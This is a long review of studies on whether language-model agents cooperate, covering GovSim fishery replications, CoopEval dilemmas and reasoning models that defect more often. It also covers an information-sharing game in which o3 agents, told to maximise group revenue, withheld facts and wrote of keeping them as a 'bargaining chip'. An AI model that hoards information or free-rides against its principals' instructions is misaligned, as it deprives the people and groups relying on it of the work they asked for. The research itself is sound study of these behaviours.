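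Besides the universalization prompt, their main evidence comes from four skill tests of 150 problems each. They compared each model's accuracy on these tests with how long it survived in GovSim. The $R^2$ in the table is the share of the variation in survival time that can be explained by a straight-line relationship with test accuracy, so 1 would be a perfect fit.

| Skill tested | $R^2$ with survival time |
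|---|---|
| Understanding how the simulation works | 0.69 |
| Choosing a sustainable harvest when alone | 0.92 |
| Calculating the limit, told that everyone harvests equally | 0.76 |
| Calculating the limit after forming a belief about what others will do | 0.82 |

These correlations are strong, but they are weaker evidence for the reasoning account than their size suggests. The highest is for the test most like the game, in which a model decides how much to take. Neither that test nor the game distinguishes inability from unwillingness. The calculation tests distinguish them better, but larger and better-trained models tend to do better on all these tests. Those models also differ from smaller ones in other ways, including how much training they have had in giving fair or cautious answers. A correlation across about fifteen models isn't enough to separate these causes.

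In the same tests, even the best models chose a sustainable harvest at most 30% of the time when asked alone. Groups of GPT-4o agents survived far more often than expected from that rate, presumably because they could talk, remember earlier months and correct one another.

### Newer models at the same lake

If poor reasoning was the trouble, models trained to reason should do better. Van Erven, Zafeirakis and colleagues (2025), in *[Re] Cooperate or Collapse*, largely reproduced the 2024 results and then added models with reasoning-oriented training, including DeepSeek-R1 and Phi-4. These outperformed general-purpose models of similar size but used more compute. Older models needed the prompt to state a limit explicitly, while newer ones handled implied limits better.

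Silverio and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducibility Study*, challenged the claim that only the largest models can sustain the resource. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a 14-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek trained on the output of its larger reasoning model, sustained it. The much larger Llama-3-70B had failed in the first simulated month in the 2024 tests.

They also tested the two parts of the universalization prompt separately. Most of the improvement came from the number, and prompts with a number consistently outperformed abstract ethical ones. This weakens the moral part of the original explanation but strengthens the claim about reasoning. If the agents had understood the limit and simply not cared, an ethical appeal should have helped more than arithmetic. However, a model told "10" may answer "10" only because no other number was suggested. In that case, the prompt replaces the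 model's reasoning and doesn't show that the model could do it.

Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues (2025) carried out the most detailed replication, *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"*. They reran eight of the original models in the fishery, three times each, and each model got the same pass or fail result as in the original study. Among the models they added, GPT-4o-mini lasted one month, while DeepSeek-V3 lasted the whole year with 99.5% efficiency, although it isn't a specialised reasoning model.

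GPT-4o-mini failed even though its five agents divided the lake equally, because they took 20 tons each and left nothing in it. When the prompt supplied the sustainable limit, the same model lasted twelve months at 100% efficiency. The agents were willing to keep to a fair and sustainable share once they knew what it was, as the reasoning account predicts.

Another experiment by Curvo and colleagues is harder to reconcile with it. They replaced the fishery with a shared house where rubbish builds up and the agents have to remove it at a personal loss, but kept the mathematics the same. Of the eleven models tested in both versions, three passed the fishery in every run and eight passed the rubbish version. Even Llama-3-8B, which had lasted two months in the fishery, kept the house habitable for a year.

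If the models had been unable to follow the arithmetic, they should have failed both versions. Curvo and colleagues suggest loss aversion, the tendency to try harder to avoid a loss than to make a gain, as an explanation. They also noticed that the agents discussed taking turns, as people do with household chores, which never happened at the lake. Another possible explanation is that too much fishing destroys the lake while too much cleaning helps the house survive, so a model might pass the rubbish version without working out anything. Either way, the result shows that a GovSim score depends a good deal on the story, as the gaps between fishery, pasture and river had already suggested.

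Curvo and colleagues also tried cross-play by mixing strong and weak models at the lake.

| Group | Average months survived |
|---|---|
| 4 DeepSeek-V3, 1 GPT-4o-mini | 12.0 |
| 3 DeepSeek-V3, 2 GPT-4o-mini | 6.3 |
| 2 DeepSeek-V3, 3 GPT-4o-mini | 1.0 |
| 4 GPT-4-turbo, 1 GPT-4o-mini | 3.7 |

In a group with four DeepSeek-V3 agents, the single GPT-4o-mini agent overfished in the first month, then cut back after hearing the others propose 10 tons each. The DeepSeek-V3 agents caught less than their share when the lake needed time to recover. With three GPT-4o-mini agents, the fish were gone before the other agents could persuade them to cut back. The GPT-4-turbo group did surprisingly badly, given that the same model never lost the fishery when it played with copies of itself. A perfect record in self-play is evidently a poor predictor of results with even one different partner.

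So the 2024 finding about size no longer holds, and 54% is best read as a result for the models available that year. How far the average has moved is less clear, because Curvo and colleagues tested only the fishery and its rubbish variant, and the best models of 2024 already had perfect records in the fishery. DeepSeek-V3's success there doesn't show that it would manage the pasture or the river, where the older models did worst.

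### A lake with hidden rules

A newer model might also pass because it has seen the problem before. The tragedy of the commons is a textbook topic, and GovSim's code and prompts have been public since 2024. In *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation*, Gupta, Zhong and colleagues (2026) worry that when a test spells out how actions lead to rewards, a model can retrieve a familiar strategy from its training data without reasoning about the situation. They built a fishery in which agents are not told their reward function and have to learn from what happens to them and to others.

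Each agent chooses an effort between 0 and 1, and its catch depends on that effort and on how many fish there are. It has to eat a fixed amount every round and starves if its savings run out. The fish that remain after the harvest, $R^+$, regrow according to

$$R(t+1) = R^+ + rR^+\left(1 - \frac{R^+}{K}\right)$$

where $K$ is the most the lake can hold and $r$ is the growth rate. Growth is slow when the lake is nearly empty or nearly full and fastest when it is half full. If $K$ is 100 and 50 fish remain, the lake gains 15 fish in the rich setting, where $r = 0.6$, but only 5 in the harsh one, where $r = 0.2$. In GovSim it would gain 50.

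The agents can see how some of their peers are doing and can give up some of their own resources to punish one of them. At the end of each round, they propose rules in ordinary language and vote on them. Some agents start with a selfish maxim, such as catching as much as possible while fish are abundant, and others with an altruistic one, such as preserving the lake for future generations. A run ends after 50 rounds, or earlier if the stock collapses or an agent starves, which can happen if it takes too little.

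Gupta and colleagues tested seven models. In the rich setting, DeepSeek-R1 often reached the 50-round cap and lasted significantly longer than every other model. It adjusted its effort quickly at first and cautiously raised it later. Whichever maxims they started with, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o soon settled on conservative rules, kept to them and lasted about 30 rounds. In the harsh setting, most groups collapsed early and DeepSeek-R1 had no clear lead. The only statistically significant difference there was between GPT-4o and Llama-3.3-70B.

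This supports the reasoning account in a setting where memory helps less, though only for one reasoning model and only when fish were plentiful. The smaller models' behaviour also supports it. In the rich setting they often lasted longer with selfish maxims, because groups that began as altruists couldn't work out how much to take and sometimes caught too little and starved.

Gupta and colleagues then tested three of the models with parts of the design removed. Groups that could neither vote on rules nor learn from their peers lasted about 16 rounds on average, the shortest of any setup. Groups that could only learn from peers did little better, at about 18, because agents tended to copy whoever had recently caught the most. Groups that could only vote lasted about 27 rounds, and 38 when all the agents started out selfish. Voting alone stabilised DeepSeek-R1 under most conditions, but GPT-4o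 lasted only about 17 rounds with it. An explicit common rule therefore seems to matter as much here as conversation did in GovSim, and DeepSeek-R1, the stronger reasoner, benefited more from it.

### When the arithmetic is no longer the obstacle

It is hard to use GovSim to tell whether agents' results reflect their reasoning or their values, because its prompt tells them to maximise their own long-run income. A far-sighted egoist and an agent that cares about its neighbours can both arrive at 10 tons and get the same score. A pass shows that the agents looked ahead and trusted one another enough to hold back, but it is very weak evidence about whether they would do so if overfishing earned them more.

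Trust becomes the main problem when agents can't communicate. Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Scene*, ran all three GovSim scenarios this way using Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, a much newer model than those tested in 2024. They measured survival as the average share of the twelve rounds that a group lasted, so their percentages aren't comparable with the 2024 survival rates. Plain agents lasted 26.5% of the game on average, or about three rounds.

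The researchers then asked the agents to predict one another's behaviour before acting, using three existing methods. These groups lasted an average of 32.2%, 16.4% and 46.5% of the game, so prediction helped with the first and third methods and did harm with the second. According to Yuan and colleagues, an agent that expects the others to harvest takes this as a reason to harvest first. When all five do this, their predictions are correct and the pool collapses. The Claude agents in the orchard followed the same pattern when they stopped saving apples for rivals who were copies of themselves. Piatti and colleagues had found that models better at forming beliefs about others survived longer, but in a group that can't talk, accurate beliefs may start the rush to harvest.

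Yuan and colleagues' own method worked much better. It asks each agent to work out from the situation whether the group must divide something, act together or take turns, and then to do its part. With this prompt, the same model lasted 85.2% of the game, or about ten rounds. The researchers used identical wording for a cooking game and a target-picking game, so the prompt can't have revealed the sustainable catch. The model therefore already had the ability to sustain the resource but didn't use it without the prompt.

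That is still a failure of reasoning in a sense, though not a failure to foresee the consequences of greed. It might equally reflect how inclined the agents are to cooperate, because a prompt to divide the work encourages them to think of themselves as a team. This ambiguity is also why we shouldn't expect better reasoning to help everywhere. In the fishery, a self-interested agent that looks ahead has reason to limit its catch. In short games where the selfish choice scores higher, stronger reasoners tend to defect more often.

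Even agents that have found a solution may not adopt it. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026) describes a version of GovSim in which five agents write laws as short computer programs and vote on them. A law can fine anyone who catches too much, move fish from one agent to another, or expel an agent. The lake can feed all five agents comfortably in one setting and only barely in a second. In the third, fishing alone can't support them all.

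The agents wrote laws that would have saved the group, then voted them down. Giving them more time to reason partly helped, as did starting them with a stocked treasury. Miscalculation can't fully explain the failure, since the agents had drafted the remedy themselves. Greed isn't the obvious explanation either, because some of the rejected laws would have removed a member, and the agents voiced ethical concern throughout.

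## Prisoner's dilemmas and public goods: when recent models defect

A selfish agent has no reason to cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma played once, unlike in GovSim, where leaving fish in the lake means it can fish there again next month. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde and colleagues tested language models in one-shot dilemmas, then changed the rules in four ways, each of which can make cooperation in a selfish player's interest.

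### Four games, six models

In two of the games, the prisoner's dilemma and the three-player public goods game, a player earns more by defecting whatever the others do. In the other two, whether a player should defect depends on what it expects its partner to do.

In the traveler's dilemma, two sellers each name a price from 2 to 5 points. If the prices match, both sellers earn that amount. If they differ, the seller with the lower price earns that price plus 2, and the other earns it minus 2. Two sellers who ask 5 get 5 each, but either could get 6 by asking 4. The other would then do better to ask 3, and the undercutting ends only when both ask 2. In the trust game, an investor decides how much to entrust to a partner, who decides at the same time whether to share the returns. Sharing always lowers the partner's score, so an investor who expects a selfish partner should entrust less.

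The models were GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, the small open model Qwen3-30B, GPT-4o, and Gemini 3 Flash, which played both with and without reasoning. All but the older GPT-4o date from 2025, and stronger models have appeared since. The researchers told each model to maximise its own total points. They labelled the actions A0, A1 and so on, so that a model couldn't recognise a textbook game by its name.

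In the one-shot games, every model except GPT-4o defected almost all the time. GPT-4o cooperated in about half of its decisions, though it defected about 80% of the time in the public goods game. Gemini defected just as consistently without reasoning as with it. Trust or the common good appeared as a reason to cooperate only in a few answers from the reasoning version of Gemini.

### Four ways to make cooperation pay

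The simplest remedy is repetition. The same players meet again and again, see what everyone did in the last three rounds, and know that each round has an 80% chance of leading to another. Suppose both players in a prisoner's dilemma cooperate until somebody defects, and from then on always defect. If $\delta$ is the chance of another round, a player who keeps cooperating can expect 2 points a round, while one who defects now gets 3 points once and 1 point a round afterwards. Cooperating is at least as good when

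$$\frac{2}{1-\delta} \ge 3 + \frac{\delta}{1-\delta}$$

which works out as $\delta \ge 1/2$. At 80%, cooperation is worth 10 points and defection only 7.

With the reputation remedy, players get a new partner every round but can see how that partner behaved recently. One version shows only the partner's own record. A fuller version also shows the records of the partner's past opponents, which helps a player tell a cheat from someone who was punishing a cheat.

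A mediator is a program that plays on behalf of anyone who delegates to it. Each agent proposes one by listing what the mediator would do for each possible number of delegating players. The agents then vote for all the proposals they approve of, and one of the most popular takes effect. A good mediator for the prisoner's dilemma cooperates if both players delegate and defects if only one does. A player who delegates alone then gets what it would have got by defecting, and if both delegate, each gets 2 points instead of 1. A mediator that cooperated even for a lone delegator would leave that player with 0 points against a defector.

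Contracts go through the same process of proposals and votes. A contract attaches a payment to each action, and it takes effect only if every player signs. Suppose a contract requires anyone who defects in the prisoner's dilemma to pay the other player 2 points. The payoffs become:

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | (2, 2) | (2, 1) |
| **A defects** | (1, 2) | (1, 1) |

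A now gets 2 points by cooperating and 1 by defecting, whatever B does. With a payment of $t$ points, and with $c_A$ and $c_B$ equal to 1 for a player who cooperates and 0 for one who defects, A's payoff is

$$u_A = 1 + (t-1)c_A + (2-t)c_B$$

so cooperating becomes the better choice as soon as $t$ is more than 1. At $t = 2$, B's choice drops out of A's payoff altogether. Signing is also in a selfish player's interest, since without the contract both players can expect to defect and get 1 point each.

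Tewolde and colleagues prove that all four remedies can sustain cooperation among players who care only about their own points, if the repeated games are likely enough to continue and the reputation records are full enough. The theorem doesn't guarantee cooperation, because defecting remains a stable outcome when everyone expects everyone else to defect.

### What the remedies achieved

In the table, the prisoner's dilemma column gives average points, from 1 if everyone defects to 2 if everyone cooperates. The other columns give the share of the possible gain from cooperation that the models achieved across all four games.

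| Remedy | Prisoner's dilemma | All four games | All four games, after selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.10 | 7% | 2% |
| Repetition | 1.77 | 59% | 99% |
| Reputation, partner's record only | 1.41 | 32% | not calculated |
| Reputation, fuller records | 1.36 | 23% | not calculated |
| Mediator | 1.83 | 70% | 100% |
| Contract | 1.84 | 80% | 100% |

Contracts worked best, partly because one good proposal is enough for the whole group. In the public goods game, 94% of the contracts the models proposed made cooperation a choice that no player could improve on. The models gave mostly selfish reasons for cooperating, usually citing their own points or the best reply to a rational opponent.

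A contract can also move points from one player to another. Under contracts in the public goods game, Qwen averaged 1.78 points, more than the 1.5 a player gets under full cooperation, while Claude averaged 0.85, less than the 1 point it would have had if everyone had defected. Claude's result varied widely across the three repetitions, so the exact figure means little, but a contract that helps the group can still leave one member worse off.

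Cooperation fell sharply when partners kept changing. In the traveler's dilemma, the models earned about 3.1 points with a fixed partner and 2.1 with changing partners, no better than the 2.2 they earned with no remedy. They defected 80–100% of the time against a partner who had defected in the previous round. Surprisingly, they cooperated less with a partner who had just cooperated than with one who had no record yet. Fuller records made outcomes worse overall, although in theory they should have made it easier to punish defectors.

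The last column simulates what might happen if users kept switching to whichever model earned more. The population starts with equal shares of the six models. Over 1,000 steps, each model's share grows or shrinks according to its payoffs against the current mix. Without a remedy, the few cooperators die out and the remaining models earn less. With repetition, a mediator or contracts, cooperation becomes almost universal. No model learns during the simulation, so some of the improvement comes from weaker models such as GPT-4o disappearing.

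### Does reasoning make models more selfish?

Earlier language models had a reputation for cooperating. The three models tested in *Nicer Than Humans* (2024) rarely defected first in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. The idea that reasoning made models less cooperative comes largely from two studies published in 2025.

*Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) first tested GPT-4o, a non-reasoning model. GPT-4o received 100 points and chose whether to keep them or put them into a pot that would be doubled and divided equally among four players. It contributed in 96 of 100 trials when answering directly, but in only 33% of trials when made to write out 15 steps of reasoning first. Asking it to reflect on its first answer reduced cooperation by 58%.

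They then compared models that answer directly with reasoning models from the same developers. The table shows how often each cooperated in 100 one-shot prisoner's dilemmas.

| Developer and models | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: GPT-4o, o1 | 95 | 16 |
| Google: Gemini 2.0 Flash, Flash Thinking | 96 | 3 |
| DeepSeek: V3, R1 | 3 | 0 |
| Anthropic: Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with and without extended thinking | 100 | 96 |

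Reasoning is associated with less cooperation in every row, but the size of the difference varies enormously. DeepSeek-V3 defected without reasoning, and Claude kept cooperating even with reasoning on. Claude is also the only clear case of the same model tested with reasoning on and off, and its cooperation barely changed. Other differences between the models may therefore partly explain the drops for OpenAI and Google.

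In a third experiment, Li and Shirado put GPT-4o and o1 into groups of four for ten rounds of the public goods game. All-GPT-4o groups earned 3,932 points on average, and all-o1 groups earned 740. In mixed groups, o1 earned more than GPT-4o by free-riding on GPT-4o's contributions, and GPT-4o gradually contributed less. A user whose agent runs on o1 might therefore be pleased with its results even as the group as a whole earned less.

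Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) gave the agents a way to enforce cooperation in *Corrupted by Reasoning*. Seven agents running on the same model played 15 rounds. In each round, an agent received 20 tokens, joined one of two groups and decided how many tokens to put into its group's pot, which the game increased by 60% and divided equally among the group's members. Members of one group also got 20 extra tokens, which they could keep or spend on rewarding and fining each other. Each token spent on a reward gave the recipient one token, and each token spent on a fine took three from the agent being fined. The agents couldn't talk to each other, and the researchers shuffled the agents' names every round.

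| Model | Average contribution, out of 20 | Share of decisions to give 5 or less |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 0% |
| o3-mini, high reasoning | 12.6 | 30% |
| o3-mini, medium reasoning | 11.1 | 0% |
| o3-mini, low reasoning | 9.3 | 7% |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 51% |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 69% |

The four ordinary models all contributed more than the reasoning models. Llama came close to the 18.3 tokens that people gave in the human experiment on which Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues based the game. But people mostly used fines to enforce cooperation, while all the models preferred rewards.

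However, o3-mini's average contributions rose with more reasoning. This is weak evidence against the idea that reasoning itself erodes cooperation, because the high setting and o1-preview each had only one run. All the reasoning models in the study also came from OpenAI.

A later paper, *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026), reports that a model's developer explained more of the variation in cooperation rates than its size, generation or reasoning ability did. The rates ranged from 1.5% to 71.5%, compared with about 37% for people in one-shot prisoner's dilemmas. Anthropic's four most advanced models all fell between 69% and 71.5%, and OpenAI's two newest small models between 1.5% and 6.3%. Tewolde and colleagues speculate that the models they tested without reasoning may defect because developers now train nearly all models on text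 written by reasoning models, which would explain why switching reasoning off no longer makes much difference.

### The memory curse

Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Memory Curse*, found that letting agents see more past rounds of a repeated game often reduced cooperation. Repetition should favour cooperation, because players can remember and respond to what happened before. The researchers ran CoopEval's four types of game for up to 500 rounds and varied how many past rounds the agents could see, from none to 80. They tested seven open models, using the same model for every player in a game. The prompts asked the agents to aim for long-term rewards and gave a 99% chance of another round.

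Agents with no memory of earlier rounds mostly defected. But when agents could remember more than a few rounds, cooperation declined in 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game. In the prisoner's dilemma, GPT-OSS-20B, a small open OpenAI model, cooperated 92% of the time when it could see two rounds and 21% when it could see 80. Five of the other models cooperated almost perfectly in the same game regardless of how many rounds they could see. In CoopEval, cooperation with a fixed partner hardly depended on memory, but Tewolde and colleagues tested only two to four rounds of memory.

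The decline owed more to the content of the record of past rounds than to the difficulty of handling a long prompt. Liu and colleagues kept the prompt at 80 rounds in the trust game but replaced the oldest 78 with invented records of mutual cooperation, and cooperation recovered substantially in all five models they tried. A stray defection leads to retaliation, and both stay in the prompt for many rounds, where they keep giving the agents reasons for distrust. When Liu and colleagues paired agents with long and short memories, the long-memory agents were usually less cooperative.

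Cooperation often declined more when the models wrote out their reasoning. In the most extreme case, Llama-3.3-70B with an 80-round memory cooperated 100% of the time when it gave only its decision, but 7% of the time when it had to reason first.

The researchers also trained another small model, Mistral-7B, on examples of forward-looking reasoning from the public goods game. With 80 rounds in view, its cooperation rose from 50% to nearly 100% in that game and from 35% to 100% in the trust game, which it hadn't trained on. They chose the examples for their style of reasoning, but 98% ended in cooperation, so the model may partly have learned to cooperate regardless of the situation. That would make it easy to exploit, and Liu and colleagues didn't report how it fared against a persistent defector.

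### Strategies for hundreds of agents

Most of these experiments involve two to seven players. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied much larger groups by asking a model once for a strategy instead of asking it for every move. The model describes its strategy in words and then turns it into a short program, which plays all 20 rounds. A developer can read and test the program before anyone uses it.

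Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini wrote a total of 9,216 strategies. Half the prompts used words such as "altruistic" to ask for a strategy that put the group first, and the other half asked for a selfish one. The strategies then played three games in groups of 4 to 256: a public goods game, a shared-resource game, and a game in which at least half the players must contribute to prevent a disaster. Each player could see only how many others had cooperated in the previous round.

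Willis and colleagues then simulated 512 users who sometimes copied the model and attitude of a user whose agent was earning more. In groups of four, these populations reached 65% of the best possible result in the public goods game, 57% in the disaster game and 91% in the shared-resource game. In groups of 64, they reached 4%, 23% and 15%, and at least four in five users ended up with selfish strategies.

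Part of the reason lies in the rules. In the public goods game, the pot always doubles, so each unit that a player contributes returns $2/n$ units to that player in a group of $n$. The net cost of contributing is

$$1 - \frac{2}{n}$$

or half a unit in a group of four and 0.97 of a unit in a group of 64. Cooperation is therefore almost twice as expensive for the individual in the larger group. Retaliation works less well there too. In a pair, a player who stops cooperating punishes the partner who defected, but in an anonymous group of 64 it punishes everyone. This may be why selection favoured cooperation in CoopEval's repeated games but not in these.

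### Self-interest or a limit on coordination

Defecting earns an agent the most points in a one-shot dilemma, so recent models may defect simply because they are good at maximizing their own score. If so, they should cooperate when cooperating earns them more points, and they often do. With a well-designed contract or mediator, the same models that had defected nearly every time cooperated in most games.

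Two other experiments support this reading. In *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (2026), Claude 4.6 Sonnet, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2 took more account of their partner's strategy than models without reasoning did. They also cooperated every time in a "harmony game", where cooperating is best for both the individual and the group. Models without reasoning sometimes failed to cooperate even in this game, so their apparent kindness in other games may have come partly from misunderstanding the payoffs.

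*Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) tests how models play when told how similar the other player is to them. All the models except GPT-4o defected in the ordinary one-shot dilemma. But as the reported similarity rose from 0% to 100%, six of the nine moved from full defection to full cooperation, with the entire switch occurring between 60% and 80%. Switching can make sense for a player that cares only about its own score. Suppose the other player makes the same choice with probability $s$ and otherwise chooses independently. In CoopEval's prisoner's dilemma, cooperating gives up 1 point but adds an expected $2s$ points from the other player's cooperation, so it raises the player's expected score when $s$ is above one half. The switch is therefore a version of Hofstadter's superrationality rather than a misunderstanding of the game.

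Self-interest is a much weaker explanation when models fail to cooperate in a game where betraying a partner gains them nothing. CoopEval checks for this with a stag hunt, in which two hunters can catch a stag together or each settle for a hare, and each does best by hunting the stag if the other does too. GPT-5.2 and GPT-4o still regularly failed to settle on the stag. The six models averaged 3.7 points without a remedy and 5 after selection. Playing safe is reasonable for a hunter who doubts its partner, so this is a coordination failure that comes from expectations rather than greed.

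In both the reputation games and the memory curse, agents got stuck in distrust even though cooperation could have earned them more over time. Gemma-3-12B's average reward in the trust game fell from 8.6 to 5.2 as its memory grew from two rounds to 80. These results are much better evidence of a limit on coordination than defections in one-shot games.

### What the prompt asks for

CoopEval's instruction to maximise points is realistic, since a firm that sends an agent to buy supplies wants it to get a good price. The instruction strongly influences the result, but it can't be the whole explanation, because neither Li and Shirado nor Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues stated a goal, and their reasoning models still defected more. The models seem to have assumed that they should collect as many points as they could. One of o1-mini's explanations was that "contributing 0 tokens allows me to maximize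 my own payoff", and in one of Li and Shirado's trials, GPT-4o listed reasoning steps that ended with ensuring self-interest.

When the prompt does state an attitude, models follow it closely. In Willis and colleagues' public goods game, Claude's strategies cooperated in 68% of the situations tested when the prompt asked for the good of the group and in 8% when it asked for selfishness. *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (2026) adds a neutral prompt. Claude 4.6's neutral strategies always cooperated with one another, and GPT-5.4 Mini's did so 88% of the time, while each model's aggressive strategies almost never cooperated with one another. Both models' neutral strategies were therefore much closer to the cooperative ones than to the aggressive ones.

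Smaller changes to the prompt can also affect cooperation. *Strategic Behavior of Large Language Models* (2023) reports that GPT models cooperated more or less depending on the story told around the same game, and a story about friends sharing something was among those that led to the most cooperation. In *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025), cooperation in a ten-round public goods game fell faster when the prompts were in Vietnamese than when they were in English. But several models in *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026) still cooperated more than people do when a choice between blue and yellow replaced the usual wording.

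## Sharing information when helping costs nothing

An agent in a prisoner's dilemma gains something by defecting. Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026), in *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, built a game without that incentive. An agent loses nothing by helping a colleague, and the prompt tells every agent to cooperate, so even a selfish agent has little reason to refuse. Several models still left most of the group's work undone.

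### Ten agents and a hundred facts

Ten copies of one model play employees of a company for 20 rounds. The game contains 100 pieces of information, such as a sales figure or a department's budget, and each agent starts with its own set. Every agent has two tasks at a time, each requiring four particular pieces. Once an agent holds all four, it can submit the task, which earns $10,000, and receive a new one. A public directory shows who holds which pieces.

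The agents take turns. On its turn, an agent can send any number of requests and replies and submit any number of finished tasks. An agent that sends a piece of information keeps a copy. It can also send a false value, which halves the revenue from the recipient's task and costs the sender nothing.

Let $n_i$ be the number of tasks agent $i$ submits and $r$ the revenue from each. Leaving false values aside, the agent's own revenue and the group's revenue are

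$$R_i = r\,n_i, \qquad W = \sum_{j=1}^{10} R_j$$

The prompt asks each agent to maximise $W$. Sending a piece of information to a colleague can raise $W$ but doesn't change the sender's own earnings, $R_i$. Yadav and colleagues call this the "instruction-utility gap". Because an agent earns nothing extra by sharing, even a weak tendency to withhold can determine the outcome.

To find the best achievable result, the researchers wrote a simple program that asks every holder for each missing piece, answers every request truthfully and submits at once. An agent moves only once per round, so it asks in one round and submits in the next. Ten agents with two tasks each can therefore finish 20 tasks every two rounds, or

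$$10 \times 2 \times \frac{20}{2} = 200$$

tasks in the whole game. The program averaged 204, slightly more than this, because copies of the pieces spread and agents needed fewer requests as the game went on.

### Eight models, one instruction

The table gives each model's average over five games as a share of the 204-task ceiling. The share of requests answered can exceed 100% because it includes pieces that agents sent without being asked.

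| Model | Share of ceiling | Requests answered | Ready tasks submitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.9% | 108.1% | 99.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64.7% | 87.7% | 89.7% |
| o3-mini | 50.4% | 94.6% | 95.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 45.8% | 52.0% | 89.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | 38.6% | 45.4% | 95.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30.5% | 65.9% | 67.9% |
| o3 | 16.9% | 60.1% | 44.6% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 5.8% | 77.0% | 11.0% |

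OpenAI's o3 is a stronger model than o3-mini, yet groups of o3 agents finished 34 tasks per game, while groups of o3-mini agents finished 103. Yadav and colleagues compared the results with the models' ratings on Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote on which of two models gave the better answer. They found a correlation of only 0.16 and concluded that capability doesn't predict cooperation. With eight models, however, a correlation has to reach about 0.7 to be statistically significant, so this result rules out a very close link but not a moderate one.

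Poor results appeared across different game lengths and group sizes. o3 reached 15% of the ceiling in ten rounds and about a quarter in thirty. With 20 agents instead of ten, o3 reached 18% and Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 73%, while DeepSeek-R1 fell to 20%.

### Automating one side of the exchange

A group can do badly because its agents don't ask for what they need or because they don't answer requests. To tell these causes apart, Yadav and colleagues had a program take over one side of the exchange at a time.

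In the first version, the program asks the listed holders for every missing piece in every round, and the agents decide whether to answer, so a low score suggests that they are holding information back. In the second version, the program truthfully answers every request and the agents only have to ask and submit, so a low score suggests that they can't do those two things.

| Model | Baseline | Program asks | Program answers |
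|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.9% | 99.1% | 89.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64.7% | 90.7% | 80.3% |
| o3-mini | 50.4% | 17.2% | 92.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 45.8% | 70.5% | 75.5% |
| GPT-5-mini | 38.6% | 18.6% | 95.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30.5% | 86.4% | 25.6% |
| o3 | 16.9% | 15.2% | 94.9% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 5.8% | 30.1% | 14.4% |

When the program made requests on behalf of o3's agents, their score fell from 16.9% to 15.2%, which suggests that asking the wrong agents, or too few of them, was not the problem. When the program answered requests instead, the score rose to 94.9%, or 194 tasks. So o3's agents could work out what they needed, ask for it and submit the result, but they had lacked answers from the other copies of o3.

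Those copies answered about 60% of requests, but one missing piece holds up a whole task. If a task needs four pieces from colleagues and each request has a 60% chance of an answer, the chance of getting all four at the first attempt is $0.6^4$, or about 13%. This is only a rough guide, because agents can ask again.

Gemini 2.5 Flash had the opposite problem. It reached 86.4% when the program requested information and only 25.6% when the program answered requests, so its agents shared information but were bad at getting what they needed.

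### Where the inference could fail

The second version shows that o3 can ask and submit, but neither version tests separately whether it can answer requests. To answer, an agent has to find the request in a long prompt, then name the right recipient, the exact pieces and their values. An agent that tries to do this and fails gets the same score as one that refuses. Yadav and colleagues allow for both possibilities when they write that agents "choose not to (or fail to) send information", though elsewhere they describe the failures as deliberate.

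When the program does the asking, agents also still have to submit their own tasks. In that version, o3 submitted only 42.6% of the tasks it had all the pieces for, compared with 100% when the program did the answering. It submitted 31 tasks per game, so about 73 must have been ready. Reluctance to help others can't explain the 42 or so unsubmitted tasks, because submitting them would have earned the agents revenue for themselves. But even 73 tasks would have been little more than a third of the ceiling, so missing answers probably account for most of the shortfall.

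The results for o3-mini and GPT-5-mini are harder to interpret, because both did much worse when the program asked on their behalf, which unwillingness alone doesn't predict. One possible reason is the number of messages. At the start, an agent lacks about seven of the eight pieces its two tasks need, so the program sends each agent roughly seven requests per round and repeats any that go unanswered. Gemini 2.5 Pro handled this load almost perfectly, but smaller models may have lost track. o3-mini still answered 76.5% of the requests in this version and 94.6% at baseline. Yadav and colleagues class it with o3 as a model that fails mainly at cooperation, but I don't think the scores support that.

 

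### What the agents wrote

Every reply had to include a note, labelled "private thoughts", explaining the agent's strategy for the turn. Yadav and colleagues searched 8,807 of these notes for phrases such as "withhold" and "bargaining chip". They found mentions of withholding, leverage or putting one's own tasks first in 39.3% of o3's notes, 8.1% of GPT-5-mini's and 2.7% of DeepSeek-R1's. The figure for each of the other five models, including o3-mini, was 0.3% or less.

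One o3 agent wrote that a piece of information "will be a great bargaining chip". Notes like this are the best evidence that o3 withheld information on purpose. However, the prompt required agents to write these notes, and Yadav and colleagues acknowledge that a note may be a rationalisation of a choice rather than its cause.

Another o3 note reads, "Await replies before sending any information so I can retain what I need." But the agent would have kept its copy of any piece it sent. The sample prompt in the paper's appendix tells agents to use the send action to "transfer" information and doesn't mention that the sender keeps it, although an agent could discover this from its own list. Some of o3's hoarding may therefore come from misreading the rules.

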